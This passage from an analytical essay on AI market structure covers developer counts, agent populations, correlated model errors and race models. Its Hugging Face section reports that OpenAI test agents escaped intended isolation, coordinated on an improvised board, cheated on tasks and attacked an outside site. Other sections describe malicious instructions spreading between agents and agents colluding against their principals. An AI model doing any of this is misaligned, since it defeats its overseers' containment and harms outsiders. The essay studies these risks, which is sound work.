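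The HHI is also an incomplete guide to the risk of conflict, because a developer with 1% of the market adds only one point to the index, even if its model is good enough to do serious damage.

### Why savings go into better models

Cheaper training would bring more developers to the frontier if technology alone fixed the price of entry. Suppose customers spend S a year on AI, each developer must spend F a year to compete, and there are n identical developers. In a standard model of competition, each earns S/n² before paying F, because extra rivals reduce both its share of the market and its profit margin. Newcomers keep entering until that income only just covers F:

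n = √(S/F)

If S is $100 billion and F is $4 billion, there is room for five developers. If F falls to $1 billion, there is room for ten.

The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that this changes when firms can spend more to win customers with a better product. He called such spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is endogenous because competition determines the amount, and sunk because a firm can't recover the money if it fails.

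Suppose a model of quality u costs F = a × u^β. Better training methods reduce a, while β describes how steeply the cost rises with quality. Each developer improves its model until further improvement would cost more than the extra customers are worth. Newcomers enter until there is no profit left. In a simplified version of Sutton's model, these two conditions are:

βF = 2S(n − 1)²/n³

F = S/n²

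Substituting the second into the first gives:

n + 1/n = 2 + β/2

Neither a nor S appears in this result, so neither cheaper training nor a bigger market increases the number of developers the market can support. For example, if β is 6.4, a 10% better model costs 84% more, and the market can support five developers. In a $100 billion market, each spends $4 billion. If training becomes twice as efficient, each still spends $4 billion but gets a model that is 11% better, so waiting for cheaper training doesn't reduce what a newcomer must spend to compete. If the market doubles, each spends $8 billion.

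Korinek and Vipra (2025) reach a related conclusion about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. In Akimitsu's summary, economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent push the market for these models towards concentration.

Spending has followed the pattern one would expect from Sutton's model. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the cost of a fixed level of performance was falling. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Investors' growing optimism about AI could again explain the increase, though.

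Sutton's result also depends on customers caring enough about quality. Many tasks don't need the best model, so developers can compete for them on price. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, expects the industry to split into a luxury tier and a mass tier. In his scenarios, a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. Meanwhile, the cost of matching the previous frontier by adapting an open-weight model falls towards $5 million. Frontier training would then cost thousands of times as much as catching up, up from about 40 times today.

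These are projections from assumed trends. Matsuoka assumes that the compute used in frontier runs grows 2.5-fold a year, half the recent rate reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so frontier costs could rise faster than he projects. His account of which companies have stopped competing at the frontier already looks doubtful. In July 2026 he described Meta as a former AI lab turning to renting out chips, but by November Meta had the fourth-ranked model on Arena.

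### What else a newcomer needs

The final training run was only part of what DeepSeek spent on V3, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found the same pattern at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and about half of its compute went to research and training. That implies it spent roughly $8 billion on research and training, not counting salaries.

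A newcomer with enough money can rent chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading American developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of that compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Two of these owners are also frontier developers.

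Spare capacity may also run out. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's total triples. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and both grew at that pace, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth can continue without dramatic economic change. When it published the estimate in May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

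Owners of older chips also have an advantage in running models. Matsuoka calculates that the full cost of moving a given amount of data through memory for a company buying new hardware in 2026 is 3.2 times what an established company spends to do the same on chips it has already paid for. Moving this data is the main constraint when a model generates text. An established company that wants to expand must also buy at current prices, so the advantage applies to its existing chips and is weak evidence about the cost of training the next model.

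Further up the supply chain, a newcomer may be unable to get an input at all. If gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1%, but the chip may be impossible to make without it. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. Akimitsu recounts that China required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. A government that controls an input like this can decide who gets to build AI hardware, even if training methods are freely available.

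Electricity is also slow to obtain, because a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008. A developer that already has a large site can keep training while a newcomer waits for power.

Growing secrecy also makes training data and methods harder to copy. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code. Still, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to pruning, removing duplicates and selecting better data. These results don't make OLMo a frontier model, but they suggest that skilled staff who work carefully on data can sometimes make up for a lack of compute.

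Skilled staff are expensive, however. When Meta tried to catch up in 2025, it offered leading researchers enormous pay packages, and Mark Zuckerberg recruited some of them personally. Meta could afford this because of its advertising business. A newcomer without other income has to persuade investors to pay.

A newcomer with a model as good as the leading ones would still have to persuade customers to switch from established developers before it could finance its next model. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue like this pays for the next model, which attracts more customers.

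### States and Chinese developers

In Sutton's model, developers leave the market when they can't make a profit. A state may fund an unprofitable developer anyway, because it doesn't want to depend on a foreign supplier. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that fear of such dependence, together with high defence spending, could produce a multipolar AI industry. It expects military contracts to help smaller countries' companies reach a viable size, as Cold War contracts helped Silicon Valley.

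So far the results are modest. By Stanford HAI's original count, South Korea produced five notable models in 2025, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong produced one each. None of the five developers with the most compute is based in these places. Chatham House, which calls its own conclusions speculative, identifies investment and infrastructure as the main barriers for smaller countries. It thinks these countries would do better if competition shifted from building the best models to using good ones.

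A national programme also doesn't have to train a model. Matsuoka points out that governments buy supercomputers to serve a public purpose and don't need to recover the cost from customers. They could use these machines to run open-weight models at prices that no commercial newcomer could match. That would give the state an AI system under its own control, but it would make it harder for domestic companies to sell theirs.

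Chinese developers are better evidence that newcomers can get near the top. They have done so with much less revenue than the American leaders and with restricted access to the best chips. Some can also draw on established businesses, and Epoch AI lists cloud computing and advertising among the ways China's leading AI firms make money indirectly from their models. The success of Chinese developers doesn't show that a small company in an average country could do the same, since China has a large home market and a government that wants an alternative to American technology.

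### Open weights as a substitute for training

Several of these Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which makes training a similar model less worthwhile for everyone else. Suppose ten companies each plan to spend $30 million on a model, and then a better one becomes available for free. Eight of them cancel their plans and adapt the free model for $1 million each. A hundred other companies that couldn't have afforded $30 million do the same. The number training from scratch has dropped from ten to two, while the number with a capable model has risen from ten to 110.

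The available figures fit this picture. Uploads to Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, have tripled since 2023, while the number of notable models released each year has fallen from 119 to 95. Academia produced only one notable model in 2025. But rising costs at the frontier could also have driven universities and small companies out of training, and many uploads are trivial variations on existing models. The figures don't measure how many developers gave up training because of open weights.

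A company that adapts an open-weight model can be an independent AI actor because it holds its own weights, even though it doesn't count as a new frontier developer. Hardware to run the model is also plentiful, since more than half of the world's AI compute was outside the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. Cheaper AI can therefore add many independent actors while the number of frontier developers stays flat or falls.

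These actors still depend on other developers to train the next model. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, companies and governments that wanted to keep up with the frontier would have to rent a model from one of the leaders or pay to train their own.

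## How many agents are running, how independent they are and who meets whom

Copying a finished AI model costs almost nothing, so the number of running agents can grow a thousandfold without a single new developer. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can spread the huge expense of training over millions of copies. If training costs F, running an agent for a year costs c, and N agents are running, then:

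average cost per agent = F/N + c

Suppose training costs F = $1 billion and each additional agent costs c = $500. The training cost works out to $1 million per agent if there are 1,000 agents, but only $100 per agent if there are ten million. Someone deciding whether to start one more agent can ignore F, because the developer has already spent it, and consider only c plus whatever markup the developer can charge.

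If c keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured, a fixed budget will pay for a thousand times as many agents after three to four and a half years. Users would probably spend some of the savings on better models or longer reasoning, so the number of agents should grow more slowly than that unless budgets rise too.

### Registered agents and working agents

Keeping an idle agent costs much less than using one. According to Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits* (2026), Microsoft charges $1 a month for an agent's account, mailbox and file storage, and charges extra whenever the agent sends an email or uses a model. Microsoft's commercial chief, Judson Althoff, spent about $100 having the company's Copilot assistant research a speech, make slides and build a 3D demo. That would keep an idle agent's account open for more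 than eight years. Companies therefore have little reason to delete agents they have stopped using, and the number of agents with accounts could be far higher than the number in use.

The largest published counts are of registered agents and come from Agent 365, a Microsoft product that companies use to keep track of their agents. Two months after its launch in May 2026, it had nearly 40 million registered agents across tens of thousands of companies, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reported that the total was over 50 million by October, up 30% in a quarter. Microsoft (2026) still put it at "more than 50 million" in mid-November.

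All of these figures come from Microsoft, which sells the product. Office 365 for IT Pros responded to the July figure by asking how many of the agents were doing useful work (*Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results*, 2026). The count also leaves out agents whose owners don't use Agent 365, such as those that hobbyists run on their own machines. It could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many agents are running worldwide.

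The market research firm IDC (2025) tries to count only agents in active use. It projects more than a billion by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025, which implies about 25 million in 2025 and growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Microsoft's registrations would grow slightly faster, nearly threefold a year, if they continued at their latest quarterly pace. IDC also expects the cost of a single agent action to fall by 87%. If each agent did as much as before, running 40 times as many would then cost only about five times as much. The forecast was made for an industry that would benefit from this growth, and its 2025 baseline is also an estimate.

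The number of companies that deploy agents is growing much more slowly, at least among the biggest. In *80% of Fortune 500 now deploying AI agents, but security lags behind*, Singh cites Microsoft data from November 2025 showing that over 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using active agents. CRN reported that by July 2026 nearly 90% were using Microsoft's tools to connect agents to company data. These figures are also self-reported and measure slightly different things. But a share already near 90% can't rise much further, so most new agents at these companies must be joining others that serve the same principal.

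Agent 365 had 40 million registered agents in July, spread across "tens of thousands of companies." If that means between 20,000 and 90,000 companies, the average company had between about 400 and 2,000 agents. The tests of independence suggest counting principals by default, which here means the companies, so the 40 million agents count as tens of thousands of actors. Calling an agent autonomous doesn't change this if "autonomous" means only that the software runs without a human in the loop, as it does for Staufer and colleagues.

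### How many can meet

If N actors can all meet one another, each has N − 1 possible partners. Multiplying N by N − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is:

N(N − 1)/2

Ten actors form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 50 million agents would form about 1.25 quadrillion. If actors deal only with a central hub, there is one link per actor, so 100 actors have 100 links.

The number of pairs is often a poor guide to the number of contacts. An agent has to spend time and money on every contact, so it can't meet everyone. If each of N agents has k contacts a day, the total is Nk/2. At ten contacts each, 100 agents have 500 contacts a day between them, and 1,000 agents have 5,000. The number of contacts grows tenfold, while the number of possible pairs grows about a hundredfold. The risk of conflict would therefore grow with the square of the population only if each agent met more partners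 as the population grew.

The number of contacts per agent, k, is likely to grow somewhat. Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people, partly because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner. Cheaper agents can also have more contacts. The total number of contacts should therefore grow faster than the number of agents, but there is no good evidence on how much faster.

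Who owns the agents also matters. Suppose 100 companies run 1,000 agents each. The agents form about 5 billion possible pairs, 99% of them between agents from different companies. But there are only 4,950 pairs of companies, and two companies can settle the terms for all their agents in one contract. If every company doubles its number of agents, the number of agent pairs quadruples and the number of company pairs stays the same. More agents might then create more chances for a dispute between the same companies, but they add no new parties to reach an agreement with.

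### How failures spread

A fault that passes from agent to agent, such as a malicious instruction, spreads much like an infection. If a faulty agent contacts k others before anyone corrects it, and each contact passes on the fault with probability p, it infects R = k × p others on average. With k at 10 and p at 8%, R is 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches an average of five, including the first, before it dies out. If k rises to 15, R becomes 1.2 and the fault can spread through much of the network, even though each contact is no more likely to pass it on.

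Such a fault can spread very quickly in an open network, where any agent can contact any other. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which a single doctored image compromised a network of up to a million agents through their routine interactions. The number of steps required grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, 1,000 agents are compromised in about ten steps and a million in about 20, so a network a thousand times larger leaves only about ten more steps to respond.

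Errors can also build up without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether it could still answer factual questions about the original. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The loss was about 6% per rewrite, which someone checking only one rewrite might accept. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a newer one would probably lose less each time, but small losses would add up more over longer chains.

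A platform puts a hub between the agents. The operator can inspect messages, cut off a faulty agent and warn the others, none of which is easy in an open network. But everyone depends on the hub. In November 2026, an outage of roughly 24 hours disrupted Microsoft's email services and Copilot. MarketBeat's *Microsoft’s Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric* reports that Althoff blamed problems with network resilience and said neither a cyberattack nor AI had caused it. Customers lost service at the same time, even if they had never dealt with one another. A hub that passes on messages without checking them may be even riskier, because every agent is then only two steps from every other.

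A company can run its agents in a closed system that outsiders can't reach, instead of on an open network. If 1,000 agents are divided evenly among ten such systems, they can form 49,500 pairs, compared with 499,500 in an open network, and a fault that starts in one system can reach at most 100 agents. Both limits depend on the barriers between systems holding, and a fault can still spread among the agents inside a system.

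Which agents deal with each other can also change over time. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents may come to prefer dealing with other AI systems because they respond faster, cost less or are more compatible. An open network could then develop hubs that nobody planned. A developer could also accidentally connect or disconnect a huge number of agents by updating a model.

### How independent copies are

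Agents can fail together without ever meeting. If thousands of companies build agents on the same model, the agents share its blind spots and dispositions, such as how readily they cooperate or how much they trust instructions from strangers. One measure of how much this matters is the effective number of agents, the number of fully independent agents whose average judgement would be as reliable as the group's.

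Suppose each agent's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely its errors vary, and the average correlation between two agents' errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The variance of the average error of N agents is:

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r)/N

For M independent agents it would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

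M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

| Agents | Effective number at r = 0.01 | At r = 0.1 | At r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.3 |

If r is the average correlation between the errors of any two agents, the effective number of agents can't exceed 1/r, however many there are. At a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 agents count as about ten, and another 999,000 add almost nothing. For example, if the 1,000 agents are 100 copies of each of ten unrelated models, and copies of the same model always make the same errors, the average correlation across all pairs is just under 0.1 and the effective number is exactly ten, one for each model.

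The effective number measures how much a group gains by pooling its judgements, for example when several agents check one another's work. It doesn't measure how much work the group can do, since 1,000 copies that all make the same mistake can still do the work of 1,000 agents. It also doesn't count the parties to a dispute, since 1,000 companies whose agents run on one model are still 1,000 separate parties.

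Agents that are alike tend to fail at the same time, though not necessarily more often. Suppose each of 1,000 agents fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail on a typical day, and there is practically no chance of 50 failing at once. If the agents are identical, none fails on 99 days out of 100, and all of them fail on the remaining day. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, but a hospital might cope with ten broken scheduling agents and not with a thousand. However, a developer that finds a shared flaw can fix it in every copy it controls with one update, which would be impossible if each agent failed in its own way.

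### How alike different models are

Using models from several developers should reduce the correlation, but perhaps not by much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. It was about the same when the researchers excluded questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data, leaving 414. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to roughly 2 to 2.5 independent ones.

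This probably exaggerates how much the models' flaws have in common. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance, their errors will be identical even if they reasoned in different ways. Some of the correlation therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison between people and models is rough.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using multiple-choice questions and measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. If a question has four options, two models that err at random will agree a third of the time. The study found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate.

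The result for accurate models is more worrying than the one for related models. A company can avoid relying on a single developer, but if the best models increasingly make the same mistakes, it may have to choose between diversity and quality. A less troubling explanation is that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, and better models may be more likely to pick those. It is also unclear whether models that make the same mistakes on test questions would behave alike as agents, where their tools, instructions and previous experiences could differ.

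Some companies already use more than one model to build agents, and Observer reports that the number of customers doing so on Microsoft's Foundry platform grew fivefold in a year. More specialised models might add more diversity. Alaska Airlines worked with Microsoft to train a model on aircraft repair codes and maintenance records, and MarketBeat reports that the airline can own the resulting weights. Such a model probably makes different mistakes from a general-purpose chatbot. Cheaper training would then make agents more diverse as well as more numerous, as long as companies used the savings to train their own models instead of renting more copies of someone else's.

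### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

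OpenAI had designed a closed system in which these agents had no links to each other. But they could all reach one piece of software, which became a hub that made information found by one agent available to hundreds of others. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% quickly took part.

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that agents from one developer can cooperate on a large scale without being asked. Agents with identical tasks formed teams. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents adopting one another's goals. Some stopped working on their own tasks.

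The agents didn't always coordinate well, even though they had the same developer and often the same model. OpenAI quotes an agent's complaint that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause, and Wijk and colleagues report that cooperation sometimes broke down into conflicts.

Shared flaws also played a large part. OpenAI found that training had reinforced a tendency to cheat on tasks, and that the agents rarely gave up on a task even when it seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Many agents with the same tendencies were therefore stuck at the same time, and each had a reason to welcome help with cheating.

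It is harder to say whether copies of one model cooperate better than a mixed group would, because there was no comparable group of agents from several developers. In a short post with the same title as the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, while an unreleased internal model was the main one involved. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account, although they believed no unmarked redaction was important to their conclusions.

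Only one developer was involved, so the harm required neither a new entrant nor a race between rivals. By the default count, the 1,200 agents also had a single principal. But OpenAI didn't want them to attack Hugging Face, so the group had departed from its principal's aims and could reasonably be counted as an additional actor. Because Hugging Face had no prior dispute with the agents, the attack is less an example of conflict in the narrow sense than of one developer's agents acting together and harming an outsider.

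### Copies that serve rival principals

OpenAI's agents all worked for the same company. Agents that share a model but work for different principals may have much less reason to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues stress that an agent can be perfectly aligned with its principal and still come into conflict, because the principals may want incompatible things.

Copyright is a likely place for this to happen. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes that creators and users of copyrighted works have agents negotiate access and payment for them. These parties were already at odds before any agents were involved. By April 2026, rights holders and AI companies had signed about 280 licensing deals, while dozens of others had gone to court. Agents could make it worthwhile to negotiate many small deals that would cost too much for people to handle, but they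 would also bring many more creators and companies into contact over the same dispute.

Being alike can help agents coordinate, as when two copies of a driving model both pull over to the right for an ambulance, but it can also make a deal harder to reach. Suppose a creator would license an article for as little as $100 and an AI company would pay up to $300, so that any price in between would leave both better off. If their agents run on the same model and it has learned to hold out for 60% of the $200 gain, the creator's agent will demand at least $220 and the company's agent will offer at most $180. They will not reach a deal, even though each agent understands exactly how the other thinks.

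If the copies are instead inclined to help each other, they may easily reach a deal that serves neither principal's interests. Jurcys and Fenwick list collusion between agents among the ways such a market could fail. Some of OpenAI's agents adopted their peers' goals, and a creator whose agent did the same with the other side's agent might avoid a lawsuit but still be badly underpaid.

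## What models of the AI race say about adding developers

Much of the argument that more AI developers mean more danger comes from mathematical models of races. In a typical model, several developers compete to build a very powerful system first, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The disaster in such a model is an accident caused by a developer's unsafe system, not a conflict between actors.

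Races could still lead to conflict, because a state or developer that is losing one may have a reason to attack the leader. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) notes that when a state's new technology threatens to shift the balance of power, its rivals may strike before the technology is ready, but the paper leaves this danger out of its model. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites two proposals for cooperation between the United States and China that would rely on the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres. If adding developers makes races fiercer, it could make such attacks more tempting, but the models can't show by how much because the developers in them choose only how fast and how carefully to work.

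### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

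Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and a team can gain at most one point by dropping every precaution. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by 3.3 points on average, so cutting corners will rarely change who wins. If µ is 0.5, they differ by at most half a point, so cutting corners can always change who wins.

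Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The easiest case is the one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case its system is now more dangerous, which costs it d/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

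se/µ = 1/n

s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own victory dangerous. When µ and e are both 1, most of the increase comes from the first few rivals, with the risk at 50% for two teams, 67% for three, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

In the public information case, every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and it takes only enough risk to discourage the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety level is the capability gap between the two teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1), so adding teams tends to bring the runner-up closer and make the leader less careful.

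In the private information case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful. If K = 1 + e(n − 1), the risk of disaster is:

1 − µn/((n + 1)K), if µ is less than K

K^n/((n + 1)µ^n), if µ is at least K

The table gives the risk from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* when e is 0.5.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
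|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

When µ is 1, cutting corners matters a lot, and five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. When µ is 4, the effect of adding teams depends on what they know. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, take full precautions unless there are more than eight of them. Teams that know only their own capability are slightly safer in a group of five than in a pair. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a disaster in this case requires a weak winner, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

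Adding teams can make even a dangerous race safer if the teams don't much mind losing to each other. At an enmity of 0.1, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 1.24, where the risk is still about 26%. At an enmity of 0.5, this doesn't happen until µ passes about 3.8, where the risk is only about 5%.

The public case is probably closest to the current frontier because anyone can compare released models, although developers also have unreleased ones. In this case, extra teams always add risk, but only because each new team is as likely as the others to be among the best two. A newcomer that everyone knows to be far behind would not change the leader's behaviour. Falling costs have mostly added such followers, so the number of frontier developers is a better estimate of n than the number of companies that can train a model.

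Emery and colleagues question the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* that the highest score always wins. In their model of two actors, a small lead raises an actor's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Public information then tends to be safer than private information, because actors who learn that they are far apart compete less hard. They find private information to be safer only when a small lead is nearly decisive.

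The other assumption is that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. When Emery and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, the risk rises, both because the loser is more likely to have cut corners and because each actor relies on the other to be careful. Adding developers would probably raise the risk further, but this can't be tested in a model with only two actors.

### The same resources divided among more firms

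A newcomer may also take chips and staff that an existing developer would otherwise have used. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Shifting resources from speed to safety makes a firm's AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it also delays the AGI and makes the firm less likely to build it first.

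The model's main result is that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. In an invented example, an industry has $60 billion. Two firms with $30 billion each might spend 40% of it on speed, or $24 billion in total. Four firms with $15 billion each might spend 60%, or $36 billion in total. With four firms, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic, even though the industry has the same total resources.

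Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Suppose, for example, that any firm's AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. A firm values its own safe AGI at 10, a rival's safe AGI at 0 and a catastrophe at −20. Building AGI first has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the firm would prefer that nobody built it, which is worth 0. But if a rival is certain to build AGI when the firm doesn't, staying out has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 20 = −10, so the firm would rather build it first.

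Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance that AGI is catastrophic depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because firms can then work on safety as well as capability. In larger markets, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A plausible reason is that firms that expect to gain from AGI spend some of the extra money on safety to protect that gain, while firms that expect to lose from AGI race mainly because others do, and spend more to keep up with rivals who also have more money.

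Cheaper development can therefore affect safety in two ways. It can let more firms in, which pushes the industry to move faster. It also lets each existing firm do more research on the same budget, as if the firm had become richer. This second effect could offset some of the harm from entry when there are few firms, but would add to it when there are many.

At the frontier, the second change has probably been larger, because leading developers have put their savings into better models and the number of developers has barely grown. Whether that is good news depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical market size, which is unclear. UChicago Harris suggests the model could explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe while racing towards AGI. But a leader who thought AGI was well worth the risk might also give such warnings, so the warnings don't show that the industry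 has passed the critical size.

The result about dividing resources also covers only some of the effects of lower costs, because a newcomer that raises its own money and buys additional chips adds to the total resources instead of taking a share of the existing ones.

### How much delay each lab will accept

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the case where each new lab brings its own compute. The labs race through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on research that makes its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Slower labs face less danger because safety research has more time to make progress before each new level of capability.

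Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. A cumulative hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Let V be the amount by which H would fall if every lab finished a month later. Gan defines the hurdle as the smallest V at which a racing lab accepts another month of delay.

The hurdle depends on five quantities:

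- N is the number of labs;
- r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion by which a payoff loses value when it comes a month later;
- P is the value of the prize for commercial leadership, which one lab wins;
- B is the value that each lab has even if it doesn't win the prize;
- k is the sensitivity of the contest, which says how much a head start improves a lab's odds.

Suppose all the labs are level and one considers finishing a month later. Its own system accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the hazard by V/N. That raises its expected payoff by the same proportion, because all its value is lost in a catastrophe. Waiting costs it r. It also gives up some of its chance of winning the prize, which falls from 1/N by k(N − 1)/N². The lost chance is worth Pk(N − 1)/N², and the lab's whole expected stake is B + P/N. Dividing one by the other gives the proportion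 of its stake that it loses, so the lab accepts the delay when:

V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)P/(N(P + NB))

Multiplying by N gives the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)P/(P + NB)

Adding labs raises both terms. Nr grows because each lab bears the full loss from waiting but counts a smaller share of the danger it prevents. The contest term grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from.

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, k at 0.075 and P at three times B. A one-year head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three labs, Nr is 0.75% and the contest term is 7.5% × 2 × 3/6 = 7.5%. These add up to about 0.083, so the labs keep up their pace unless all of them delaying by a month would reduce cumulative hazard by at least that much. Such a reduction would lower a 75% probability of catastrophe to about 73%.

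| Labs | Nr, % a month | Contest term, % a month | Hurdle, % a month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These probabilities come from a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He assumes that racing labs use half their compute for capability research, and chooses k so that this is an equilibrium. The figures for two and four labs follow from these choices. Adding a fifth lab changes nothing because four labs already use all their compute for capability research, except the 5% reserved for safety.

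The contest accounts for most of the hurdle, so the usefulness of a head start may matter as much as the number of labs competing for it. If a head start were half as useful, three labs would use 8% of their compute for capability research and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. That is slightly better than the result of removing one of the three labs while a head start stays as useful as before.

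### More labs, each going slower

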